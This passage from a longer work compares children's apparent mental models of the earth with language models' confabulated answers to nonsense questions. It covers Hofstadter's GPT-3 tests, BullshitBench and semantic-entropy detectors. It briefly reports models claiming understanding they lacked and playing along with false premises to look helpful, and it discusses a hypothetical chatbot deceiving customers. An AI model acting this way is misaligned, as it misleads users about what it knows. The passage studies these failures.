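There are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible combinations of answers to the four questions. If children have mental models, a few combinations should be much commoner than the rest. If they have only picked up separate facts, the answers should be almost independent, like coin tosses, and multiplying the proportions should show how common each combination will be. For four correct answers, this gives

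0.85 × 0.67 × 0.71 × 0.53 ≈ 0.21

If the children's answers had been independent of each other, about 21% of the children would have got everything right. Of the 162 who answered all four questions, 44 did, or 27%. Mental models aren't needed to explain this small excess, because older children know more in general and so are more likely to get every question right. Nobes and colleagues also counted every combination of answers that matched one of Vosniadou and Brewer's models. They found 36% of the children consistent, compared with the 31% expected from independent answers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only one child gave the complete set of flat-earth answers, and none used both the ball and the disc to show two earths.

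They then showed that a researcher who looked at the same data first and then named the six most common combinations of answers "models" would have found most of the children consistent. Those six combinations covered 77% of the children, close to Vosniadou and Brewer's 82%. But the six most common combinations would also have covered 77% if each child's answers had been independent of one another.

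The study shows more convincingly that loose scoring can mislead than that children have no models. Only about 25 children chose a shape other than the ball, so the study had few children to test for belief in a flat or flattened earth. A child who thought that people live inside a hollow ball might also have chosen the plain ball, since a hollow earth would look the same from outside. The youngest children's answers also departed more from what would be expected if each answer were independent of the others, which Nobes and colleagues took as a possible sign of modest coherence.

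Other studies also got more scientific answers by changing the task. Siegal, Butterworth and Newcombe had used plastic models and forced-choice questions in Australia and England. Nobes and colleagues report that even Australian four- and five-year-olds often knew some of the science, and that most children who lacked the full scientific picture gave inconsistent answers. In *Children's representations of the earth*, Panagiotaki, Nobes and Banerjee varied the type of question and the materials separately with 59 six-year-olds. More of the children seemed to have naive mental models when the questions were open rather than forced-choice, and when the task used drawings rather than solid models.

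In *Mental models or methodological artefacts*, Nobes and Panagiotaki (2009) gave the original test to adults, who also produced "naive" answers. Presumably few of these adults thought they lived on a disc or inside a ball. If a confusing task can lead adults who know better to give such answers, it may do the same to children.

### The reply from Athens

Vosniadou, Skopeliti and Ikospentaki (2004), in *Modes of knowing and ways of reasoning in elementary astronomy*, compared the two methods directly. They gave 72 first- and third-graders in Athens either open questions and modelling clay or forced-choice questions and ready-made shapes. Greek lecture slides from the University of Athens, *Θεωρητικά και Μεθοδολογικά Ζητήµατα στο Πρόβληµα της Εννοιολογικής Αλλαγής* ("Theoretical and Methodological Issues in the Problem of Conceptual Change"), break down the results for what appears to be the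 same experiment. Combining the two grades gives these totals:

| Model | Open questions | Forced-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere with people all over it | 8 | 15 |
| Sphere with people only on top | 7 | 8 |
| Hollow sphere, disc or flat earth | 15 | 0 |
| Mixed | 6 | 13 |

With open questions, the answers of 30 of 36 children (83%) fitted a model, almost the same proportion as in 1992. With forced-choice questions, only 23 of 36 did (64%), but nearly twice as many children gave the scientific answers as with open questions. The Athens group argues that the two methods tap different forms of knowledge. A child may recognise the right answer among several because she has heard it before, but she has to use what she has heard to explain where people live on a ball she has made herself.

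They also complain that forced-choice questions push children towards the scientific answer. In their version of the test, the interviewer asked most of the later questions about a ready-made ball, even if the child had chosen a different shape, such as the disc. But that can't explain the results from East London, where the children kept the shapes they had chosen.

The Athens experiment answers one objection to the 1992 scoring, because this time the researchers allowed no deviations. But their categories were still generous. A child who says the earth is like a ball, makes a ball out of clay and says it has no end can fit a model whether or not she thinks people can live at the bottom. If she says they can, she has the scientific model. If she says they can't, she may have a sphere without gravity, which was not among the six models of 1992. We learn what she thinks from her answer about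 the bottom, but it could hardly have shown that she was inconsistent.

### Answering again with a globe

A second experiment reported on the slides questioned 84 children twice about the shape of the earth, first with open questions and then with a globe or a map in front of them. Before the first-graders saw the globe, 75% gave answers that fitted an unscientific model and 10% gave mixed answers. With the globe in front of them, only 10% fitted an unscientific model, but 65% gave mixed answers. The proportion with the scientific model rose only from 15% to 25%. The map also made the children's answers less consistent.

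With the globe present, 80% of the first-graders said that people can live at the bottom of the earth. But 40% said that if a girl standing there let go of a ball, it would go off into space. So at least a fifth of them said both.

Vosniadou, Skopeliti and Ikospentaki (2005), in *Reconsidering the role of artifacts in reasoning*, explain that children normally distort what adults tell them to fit their own ideas, but can't do this with a globe in view and so contradict themselves. This explanation is plausible, but it allows both consistent and inconsistent answers to count as evidence for the same underlying ideas. The mistake about the ball is more informative, since we would expect it from someone who thinks that "down" is the same direction everywhere. However, a child who had learned that things fall down, but never connected this with the shape of the earth, might say the same.

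### A test with every model among the choices

Straatemeier, van der Maas and Jansen (2008), in *Children's knowledge of the earth*, tried to answer the objections from both sides. They gave a written test with pictures to 328 Dutch children, then a revised version to 381 others. The pictures included the most common naive models found in Western countries, so a child who believed in a hollow earth could say so, and no interviewer had to interpret the answers.

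They analysed the results with latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. If some children believe in a flat earth, the method should find a group whose members are likely both to choose the flat shape and to put people only on top of it. It allows for occasional slips, but it measures how well the groups fit the data instead of relying on a researcher to decide how many slips to forgive. It can also find models of the earth that nobody expected.

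Straatemeier and colleagues did not find Vosniadou and Brewer's naive models in their analysis. The children's answers became more consistent with age, as we would expect if children collect separate facts and connect them only when they learn the scientific view. Vosniadou's group in Athens can still object that children taking the test recognise a model of the earth instead of constructing one. Straatemeier and colleagues reply that if mental models matter as much to children's thinking as the group claims, they should influence both kinds of answer.

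### What stays the same in the child

The consistency that Vosniadou and Brewer found depended heavily on their method. The scoring explains some of it, but not all, because stricter scoring in Athens gave almost the same figure. The questions mattered more. Putting a globe on the table made most of the first-graders inconsistent within one session, and a settled belief in a hollow earth probably wouldn't disappear so quickly.

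In *Mental Models of the Day/Night Cycle*, Vosniadou and Brewer (1994) hold that people usually create mental models on the spot to deal with a question. What lasts is a few assumptions, chiefly that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall. The theory therefore doesn't require a standing belief in a hollow earth, which would be one of Piaget's liberated convictions. The child would be in a similar position to the girl who can't borrow, because the child's assumptions would limit her to a few possible earths without determining which one she describes on a given day.

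Vosniadou's later work allows children's ideas to be even less unified. Kyriakopoulou and Vosniadou (2020) report research in which scientific ideas exist alongside the earlier ones instead of replacing them. A child could then treat the earth as round when answering questions about space and flat when answering questions about walking, much as Lewis used different fragments for the street and the railroad.

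The most direct test of whether a child has a model would be to predict her next mistake, as with the subtraction. A researcher could work out her model from a few answers, write down what it implies about something she has probably never considered, and only then ask her. A child who thinks we live inside a hollow ball should expect a rocket that flies straight up to hit the inside of the ball. A child who believes there are two earths should think the rocket could leave the ground and land on the earth.

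## Nonsense questions put to GPT-3, to people and to current models

In June 2022 *The Economist* published an essay by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter describing odd questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had put to GPT-3. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 2016. Asked when Egypt had been transported across the bridge, it gave a date in October 2017. It also answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a cumulonimbus cloud contains about 1,000 pieces of sound. Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

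All of these are false-premise questions, because each presupposes something untrue or impossible. Hofstadter's argument from them runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone who understood the question about the bridge would notice that the thing never happened, and would say so.
2. GPT-3 gave a date.
3. So GPT-3 did not understand the question.

The date does conflict with what any adult knows, and it is a confabulation, since GPT-3 can't have learned the date of a journey that never happened. But step 1 is open to doubt, because a speaker might understand a question and answer it anyway. Hofstadter and Bender also didn't ask the kind of follow-up question that made Stich's conversation with Mrs T interesting. If they had asked whether anyone had ever moved the Golden Gate Bridge, a "no" would have shown that GPT-3 had the relevant fact and failed to use it.

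### Bonks in a quoit

Two years earlier, the software engineer Kevin Lacker (2020), in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, had found that GPT-3 would answer almost anything. He began each session with five ordinary questions and their answers, such as who was president in 1955, so that GPT-3 would continue in the same style. He then asked nonsense questions, and GPT-3 answered that the sun has one eye, that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and that there are three bonks in a quoit (a ring thrown at a peg). When he asked whether it understood these questions, it answered that it did.

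Some of the wrong answers were better than others. Lacker asked who was president of the United States in 1700, 1650, 1620 and 1600, before the country existed. GPT-3 named William Penn, who founded Pennsylvania; Richard Bennett, who governed Virginia in the 1650s; and James I and Elizabeth I, who ruled England in 1620 and 1600. Lacker thought these were, in a sense, good guesses. They resemble the answers of Moscovitch's patient, who kept changing the dates of the Second World War but always put it within his own lifetime. In both cases, some real knowledge limited the made-up answers.

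GPT-3's answer about bonks had no such limits. When another user asked the question after a different opening text, GPT-3's most likely answer, apart from a refusal, was two bonks instead of three.

### Telling the model that a question may be nonsense

That other user was following up on a suggestion from Nick Cammarata of OpenAI, who thought the problem was Lacker's opening text. GPT-3 continues a text in whatever way seems most likely, so if every question in a quiz has received a plain answer, it will probably give the next one a plain answer too. Cammarata wrote an opening in which a brilliant AI answers normal questions but says "yo be real" to nonsense. He added two examples of nonsense, and GPT-3 began to reject Lacker's questions.

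*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a longer test of the same idea in 2020. With more examples in the opening text, GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions, including "How much does red weigh?" and "What is the capital of Ninety?" It missed only a question about the volume of a square, which a hurried person might miss too. It accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions, and five of the seven it rejected were ones nobody could be expected to answer, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Caesar.

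These totals slightly overstate GPT-3's performance. At first it rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because both of the "how" questions among its examples were nonsense. The tester added two sensible "how" questions to the opening, GPT-3 then answered correctly, and the tester counted this as a success. The tester also rewrote some of the nonsense examples as sensible questions, and GPT-3 rejected six of the eight rewrites, which the totals leave out. It rejected "Where do people learn to play piano?" because "Where do rocks learn to play piano?" was one of the nonsense examples, a mistake that somebody who understood why rocks can't learn the piano would not make. It did accept "How do I learn to play piano?"

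After Hofstadter's essay appeared, a poster on an internet forum gave a newer version of GPT-3 a similar warning. The poster tossed a coin before each question to decide whether it would be nonsense or real, and GPT-3 distinguished Hofstadter and Bender's questions from the real ones. Slides by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, hosted by the National Academies in Washington, likewise show GPT-3 answering "Nonsense" to the bridge question once its opening text allows for that reply.

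The slides also show it answering "Nonsense" to another of Hofstadter's questions, about the world record for walking across the English Channel. Without the warning, it had answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. The question is not obviously nonsense, because in 2015 a Sudanese man walked nearly the whole length of the Channel Tunnel before the police arrested him. An examiner who marks answers as sense or nonsense needs to know at least as much about the world as the speaker does.

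### Whether the warning makes the task too easy

A defender of Hofstadter can reply that the warning gives away most of the answer. People rarely write nonsense questions in earnest, so a model trained on their writing should give any question a very high probability of making sense until it has strong evidence otherwise. A speaker who knows what bridges are and how big Egypt is has that evidence, while one who doesn't will go along with the question. Similarly, if a stranger asks when the ferry to Birmingham leaves, anyone who knows England will object at once, because Birmingham is far from the sea. Someone who has never heard of Birmingham will probably look for a timetable, unless a friend has warned her that some of the questions are tricks.

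Bayes' rule shows how much difference a warning can make:

odds of nonsense after reading the question = odds before reading it × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely these words are in a nonsense question than in a sensible one. A reader needs odds of 4 to 1 to be 80% sure that a question is nonsense. If only one question in 10,000 is nonsense, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and the evidence needs a strength of about 40,000 to raise them to 4 to 1. If a warning raises the starting chance to one in three, the odds start at 1 to 2, and a strength of 8 is enough.

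Superficial cues might supply evidence of that weaker kind. Hofstadter and Bender asked why President Obama doesn't have a prime number of friends, and a program could guess that something is wrong merely because texts about presidents seldom mention prime numbers. The piano questions suggest that GPT-3 relied partly on such cues, but cues can't explain every success. Eggs, eating and breakfast often appear together in texts, and the question about fried eggs is wrong only because it has the eggs doing the eating.

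GPT-3 was predicting text, not trying to judge whether questions make sense. This is a weak objection to the defence, because people respond differently to nonsense than to ordinary questions, so telling them apart helps a model predict text. A better objection is that the opening text can affect the answer more than the absurdity of the question does. If every question so far in a quiz has received a straight answer, the next is likely to receive one too, even if it is absurd, and each absurd answer makes another more likely. Lacker's sessions may therefore reflect his opening text as much as GPT-3 itself.

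The argument from priors therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Hofstadter's. GPT-3 had learned something about which questions make sense, because otherwise the warning could not have helped. But that knowledge was too weak, or too loosely tied to the question, to stop it from giving a date without a warning.

### A third possible answer

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, instead of sense from nonsense. If so, the warning should make it reject meaningful questions that hardly anyone would ask. Davis (2022) also pointed out that in conversation, "yo be real" is a fair reply to a sensible question that nobody could be expected to answer, so a model that says it about Cleopatra's breakfast hasn't clearly made a mistake. He therefore told GPT-3 to answer if it knew the answer, to say "I don't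 know" if the question was meaningful but it didn't know the answer, and to say "yo be real" only to nonsense.

GPT-3 answered some of the questions well. It replied that it didn't know the name of the prophet Amos's mother, and it replied "Yo be real" to a question about Amos's pet lobster. It denied that Lady Gaga's lawyer owns the Golden Gate Bridge. But it also replied "Yo be real" when Davis asked whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand, and whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, which takes only a little counting (nine muses and eight planets). As Davis had predicted, it sometimes treated unusual questions as meaningless.

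GPT-3 also answered that it didn't know things almost anyone could work out, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, whether Charlemagne ever smoked tobacco, and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. It answered seven questions outright and got five of them right. One of the other two was about a solar eclipse visible from Buffalo. GPT-3 correctly gave the date of one, 8 April 2024, but added another on 7 April.

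Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance but was not reliable, and noted that his sample of about two dozen questions was very small. The answer about Homer is the most telling, because a speaker who connected the *Iliad* with ancient Greece and Gettysburg with the American Civil War could answer correctly without having read either text. The warning taught GPT-3 when not to answer, but it did not make GPT-3 draw the conclusion that follows from those facts.

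Davis asked GPT-3 some of the same questions using the forum poster's original warning, which didn't mention "I don't know". GPT-3 then gave wrong answers to the ones where it had previously admitted ignorance, so whether it confabulated depended partly on which replies the opening text allowed.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and the engineer Riley Goodside soon showed that it could handle Hofstadter's questions without being warned that they might be nonsense. This is better evidence of understanding, by the argument from priors, than anything GPT-3 did after a warning. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human ratings of its answers, and if raters reward objections to silly questions, the training may have the same effect as a warning.

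Hofstadter's opinion of language models soon rose. In an interview from June 2023, excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said that with systems such as GPT-4 there seemed to be something that merits the word "I". He was terrified by how quickly they were improving, but said they still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people. In the excerpts he changes his mind about where the technology is going but doesn't return to the bridge question, so his argument from nonsense questions has to be judged on its own merits.

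### What people do with such questions

Step 1 of that argument is a claim about how people behave when they understand a question. Psychologists had been testing such claims for decades, and had found that people answer many questions they should reject.

In 1981 Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked students how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. The man in the story is Noah, but 81% of the students who knew the story gave a number, usually "two". Nobody rushed them, they read each question aloud before answering, and the experimenters had told them to say so if something was wrong with a question. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and the task on which Kan's confabulating patients did so badly is based on it.

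As in Kan's task, the mistake depends on how similar the two names are. Moses and Noah are both old men in the early books of the Bible who receive orders from God, and both have a story involving a lot of water. Hardly anyone makes the mistake when the question names Nixon instead. The usual explanation is that people only roughly check a question against what they know, and accept it if it fits well enough. This is usually sensible, because speakers often get a name slightly wrong and their listeners still know what they mean.

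So the Moses illusion only partly excuses GPT-3's answers. The question about walking across the Channel is rather like the one about Moses, since people do swim across it and 18 hours is a believable time for a swimmer. But the story of the bridge in Egypt isn't close to anything true. Accepting it is more like accepting Nixon on the ark, which healthy adults don't do.

Children accept stranger questions than adults do. In *On Asking Children Bizarre Questions*, Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve (1980) asked five- and seven-year-olds questions such as "Is milk bigger than water?" and "Is red heavier than yellow?" Nearly all of the children answered, and many gave reasons. They often supplied something that the question lacked. The question about colours makes sense, for example, to a child who thinks of two pots of paint. Hughes and Grieve warned other researchers, who tend to assume that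 a child who answers a question has understood it as intended. The warning applies to the answers that children gave Vosniadou and Brewer about where the earth ends.

Later research made children look less gullible. In 2000 Amanda Waterman, Mark Blades and Christopher Spencer compared nonsense questions that a child could answer with "yes" or "no", such as whether a jumper is angrier than a tree, with open ones, such as what feet have for breakfast. Children usually answered the yes-or-no questions, though some may have said "no" to reject the idea that a jumper can be angry. They mostly responded to the open questions by saying that they didn't know or didn't understand, and they were good at telling silly questions from sensible ones when asked. GPT-3 does badly in this comparison, because "What do fried eggs eat for breakfast?" is an open question and GPT-3 answered it by naming foods.

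In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, George Bishop and colleagues (1980) surveyed people in Cincinnati about the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist. Interviewers said that some people wanted to repeal the act and asked respondents whether they agreed. About a third gave an opinion. When interviewers first asked whether respondents had an opinion on the matter, about a tenth or less gave one. Being allowed to have no opinion affected respondents much as being allowed to say "I don't know" affected GPT-3.

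Many of these opinions weren't random. *The Washington Post* asked Americans a similar question in 1995, telling some that President Clinton wanted to repeal the act and others that Republicans in Congress did. Democrats and Republicans tended to side with their own party. Someone who favors repeal because her party does, and who thinks her party is usually right, is applying a rule that she would also apply to real laws. Her answer is closer to a reasoned error than to a confabulation, even though the act doesn't exist.

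### Not knowing, not noticing and playing along

These people went wrong for different reasons, and one answer alone doesn't reveal which reason applies.

| Why the speaker answers | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know that the premise is false. | A voter has never heard of the Public Affairs Act and assumes that it exists. | She accepts the same premise when someone asks about it directly. |
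| She knows but doesn't notice. | A student says that Moses took two of each animal. | She says "Noah" when someone asks who built the ark. |
| She notices but plays along. | A child picks a heavier colour because the adult seems to want an answer. | She calls the question silly once someone makes that an acceptable reply. |

Only the first of these explanations is a lack of knowledge about the subject, and someone who lacks that knowledge may still understand the words, as the voter understands what it means to repeal an act. Hofstadter's argument depends on GPT-3 lacking something much more basic, and his questions can't show that it did unless someone rules out the other two explanations.

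There is some evidence that GPT-3 lacked relevant knowledge, and some that it had the knowledge but answered nonsense questions as if they made sense. When Lacker asked it whether a toaster or a pencil is heavier, it chose the pencil. That question was sensible, so the error seems to reflect a gap in knowledge. But GPT-3 also rejected dozens of nonsense questions when the opening text gave it that option. Without relevant knowledge, it could have done so only by luck or by using superficial cues.

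It is harder to tell whether GPT-3 failed to notice the absurdity or played along with it. A child plays along to please an adult, a motive that a program that only continues text doesn't have. Still, a quiz in which every question gets a straight answer similarly pushes the program to give another. "Playing along" describes later models more naturally, because developers train them on human ratings, and raters may prefer an answer that looks helpful to one that finds fault with their question. Even when a model's answer doesn't mention an oddity, researchers sometimes find signs of it inside the model, but users see only the answer.

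### A hundred questions for experts

By 2026, questions about bridges in Egypt had become too easy to separate good models from bad. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench uses professional jargon instead. One legal prompt mentions the "fiduciary intensity" of passages in a board's resolution, which lawyers don't measure, though it sounds like something they might. *BullshitBench v2* (Gostev, 2026) describes 100 such prompts, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. They use 13 techniques for producing nonsense, such as inventing a plausible framework, applying a real mechanism where it can't work, and nesting one piece of nonsense inside another. Nothing warns the model that a prompt may be nonsense.

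Three other models score each answer. An answer gets 2 points ("clear pushback") if it clearly rejects the broken premise, 1 point ("partial challenge") if it raises problems but still works with the premise, and 0 points if it treats the nonsense as valid. The final score is the average of the three models' scores.

Arena, a company that ranks AI models, reported on an early round with 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%:

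| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent version (xAI) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 48% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 2% |

This ability is recent. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, every model accepted at least half of the nonsense until late 2025, when Anthropic's models began to improve sharply. They rejected more than 70% of the prompts and later more than 90%, while the GPT and Gemini models stayed well behind.

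Size alone doesn't explain the differences. DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while Qwen 3.5 has 397 billion and did far better. Newer models didn't always beat older ones either. Google's rate fell from 48% to 37% between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Arena infers that developers can train models to reject nonsense, and that the ability doesn't simply come with scale. That seems right, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. A model that rejects more nonsense after such training may have come to understand more about law and medicine, or it may only have become more likely to point out nonsense it could already recognize.

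A low score also differs from a wrong answer about the bridge, because adults know that the bridge stayed in California, but many would take "fiduciary intensity" for a real term, as Bishop's respondents took the Public Affairs Act for a real law. Without scores from human lawyers and doctors, we don't know how many of the prompts a competent person would accept as sensible.

### Why more reasoning sometimes lowers the score

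Arena found that reasoning at length before answering did not reliably help models catch nonsense, and several families of models scored lower with reasoning on. Arena suggests this is because developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, so the models use the extra reasoning to build an answer instead of checking whether the question makes sense.

*BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, an independent study of the published data, compares 25 pairs of results in which the same model answered with less and with more reasoning. With more reasoning, the score rose in 8 pairs, fell in 11 and stayed about the same in 6. Scores mostly rose for Anthropic's models and mostly fell for those of OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot.

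The *Critique* attributes part of this to the length of the answers. Judges have to consider whether the answer outweighs the objection, so a model that objects in its first sentence and then writes three pages of advice is likely to lose points. Reasoning made Claude's answers slightly shorter and other models' answers longer. On the scale from 0 to 2, scores fell by an average of 0.114 where answers got longer and rose by 0.040 where they got shorter. The correlation between the changes in length and score was only −0.38, so length leaves most of the variation unexplained.

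The *Critique*'s best example is less convincing than it seems. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro told a user that there was "zero attributable elasticity" of the kind the prompt asked about, and got full marks. With reasoning, it called the prompt a magnificent question and built an answer from several psychological theories, and all three judges gave it zero. The *Critique* interprets the second answer as a sign of deeper understanding that the scoring failed to reward. But the words it quotes don't suggest that the quantity doesn't exist. They look much more like HW's adoption story, in which a man used his extensive relevant knowledge to make a false claim coherent, so Arena's explanation fits this example better.

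### Rejecting nonsense and recognising it

The *Critique* mainly objects that BullshitBench scores what a model does but calls the result a "detection rate". Under the scoring rules, a model that sees through the jargon, treats it as a metaphor and tries to be helpful gets the same zero as one that suspects nothing. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, noticed the problem and played along. It remarked that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, then offered a definition and built a scoring system on it, and all three judges gave it zero.

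To find out how common this is, the *Critique* searched the 3,242 failing answers for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in 194, or about 6%. The search probably missed some failing answers that recognised the nonsense, because these phrases appeared in only about a third of the answers that clearly rejected it. A wider search, which included words like "metaphor", brought the figure to about 25%. But those words were more common in failing answers than in successful ones, and an answer that praises the metaphor and then starts calculating hasn't recognised the nonsense, so the *Critique* is right to rely on the lower figure.

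If it is roughly correct, most failing answers show no sign that the model detected a problem, and giving credit for the exceptions would hardly change the ranking. The complaint also matters less for judging whether a model is safe to use than for inferring from the score what the model understands, which is the inference Hofstadter made about GPT-3. As the *Critique* concedes, a patient who gets a treatment plan based on an invented concept is no better off if the model detected signs of a problem but did not report them.

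The rate of clear pushback also leaves out partial challenges. In May 2026 Gostev added a version of GPT-5.5 that clearly rejected 34 of the 100 prompts, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27, so its rate is 34% even though it raised some problem with 73 prompts. The judges don't always agree on how to classify responses. Arena puts their agreement at roughly 80%, while the *Critique* counts any split among the three and finds one in 30% of cases. The judge from OpenAI scored OpenAI's models about a quarter of a point higher than the other judges did. These disagreements could change the order of models with similar scores, but not the gap between 2% and 91%.

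A more serious limitation is that all 100 prompts are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would get a perfect score. In the 2020 test, GPT-3 with its warning rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions (93%), but it also rejected 2 of the 26 sensible questions that had a reasonable answer. A test containing only nonsense would miss those mistaken rejections. If a user asked 10,000 questions and 100 were nonsense, GPT-3 would, at those rates, reject about 93 of the nonsense questions and about 760 of the sensible ones, so roughly nine out of ten of its objections would be mistaken.

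## Asking a language model the same question many times

Someone who makes up an answer will probably make up a different one next time, while someone with a sincere but mistaken belief should give the same answer again. This test worked on the patient whose dates for the Second World War kept changing, but it is hard to apply to most people because they remember what they said. A liar can stick to his story, and a child may change a sincere answer when an adult asks again.

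Language models allow a cleaner test because researchers can ask the same question fifty times, each time in a new conversation with no trace of the earlier answers. The answers can vary because the model gives a probability to every word that could come next, and a program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the program always takes the most probable word, and at higher settings it takes less probable words more often.

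### Invention, good faith and deceit

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggested using repetition to find out why a chatbot says something false. A person may say something false because she believes it, because she wants to deceive, or because she tends to make things up. Shanahan and colleagues think only the last reason applies literally to a chatbot, which in their view has no beliefs or intentions. But a chatbot can play a character who has them. If its training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, it may say that France are the champions. It is then playing a helpful, well-informed person from 2018, and its error resembles one made in good faith.

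They argue that a chatbot that is making things up will give answers with widely different meanings when a user regenerates its reply. If it has learned something false and is playing an honest character, its answers will hardly vary. A chatbot playing a deceiver may also repeat itself, but its story should change with the listener. Suppose it plays a dishonest car dealer with two customers, one who knows only the car's mileage and one who knows only its age. The dealer will lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so a user who plays both customers can catch the lies.

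Their best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which couldn't happen if it had chosen one at the start. Similarly, HW's claim that his children were adopted fitted what he had already said. Agreement within a single conversation is therefore weak evidence that the answers were based on anything settled beforehand.

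The test works well for the World Cup example. A model that says France are the champions should also name Didier Deschamps as the champions' coach, so its mistake would count as a reasoned error. But Shanahan and colleagues didn't measure how often repeating a question correctly identifies the kind of error. They were also writing mainly about base models, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet to be good assistants, and they left open how far their account applies to models trained as assistants.

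### Semantic entropy

A year later, Sebastian Farquhar and three colleagues at Oxford turned the idea into a measurement. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, they set out to detect confabulations, which they define as arbitrary wrong answers. For example, when asked repeatedly, in the same words, what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

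Counting different wordings would not work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Their method therefore has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. They used ten answers per question in their main tests.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Another language model judges this, with the question in view.
3. Work out the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

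If *p* is the share of the answers in a group, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. Suppose a model says five times that a bridge opened in 1931, three times that it opened in 1932, and twice that it opened in 1936. The three groups contribute 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, so *H* is about 1.03 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten different ones give 2.30. (The full method weights the answers by the model's own probabilities, but counting them works about as well.)

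The result depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. In one case the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. In another, according to the team's blog post, it counted "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. Entropy also ignores how far apart the answers are. If the model had dated the bridge to 1931, 1066 and 44 BC in the same proportions, *H* would still be 1.03, although the original dates suggest that the model has learned roughly when the bridge opened.

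Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six chat models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and school arithmetic. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. A version for longer texts also beat simpler checks on 150 claims that GPT-4 made in short biographies of 21 people.

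These scores measure how well the method finds wrong answers, whatever their cause. Farquhar and colleagues infer from its success that confabulations make up a large part of models' errors, which is reasonable for the models of the time. They excluded consistent mistakes from their definition of confabulation because they thought those had other causes, such as false statements in the training text. Farquhar warned in a University of Oxford press release, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

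Varying answers don't prove ignorance either. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* takes incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable belief about it, but a model without a stable belief may still have the information. Kim and colleagues took trivia questions that two small models had got wrong and asked them again with different wording and settings. For 62% of these questions, at least one new attempt produced the right answer. Some of those successes must have been lucky guesses, since typically only 13 to 17% of the rewordings worked.

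### Mistakes that repeat every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, examined the errors that Farquhar had warned about. They call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and fifteen random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. This standard is strict, since a model that gave the same wrong answer 95% of the time would meet it only about 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵).

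For each model, the researchers built two equally large sets of errors, one self-consistent and one not, and mixed each with correct answers. On science questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on the inconsistent errors but 0.46, worse than chance, on the self-consistent ones.

The definition almost guarantees a score like that, because a detector that looks for variation can't find errors that Tan and colleagues selected for having none. The score falls below 0.5 because some correct answers vary a little, so the detector rates them as less trustworthy than the wrong ones. The results for other detectors are more informative because the definition didn't require them to fail. The score for asking the model whether its answer was true dropped from 0.76 to 0.63, and the score for a classifier trained on the model's internal activity dropped from 0.92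 to 0.79. So these errors are harder to distinguish from correct answers, even with methods that don't use repetition.

Tan and colleagues also compared models ranging from one billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If that trend continues, repeating a question will expose a shrinking share of models' mistakes. The models tested are now old, and the study does not establish what causes these errors.

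### Agreement as evidence

Repeated sampling is also commonly used to choose an answer. In majority voting, a program asks a model the same question several times and returns the most common answer. In *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) even hypothesized that "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness".

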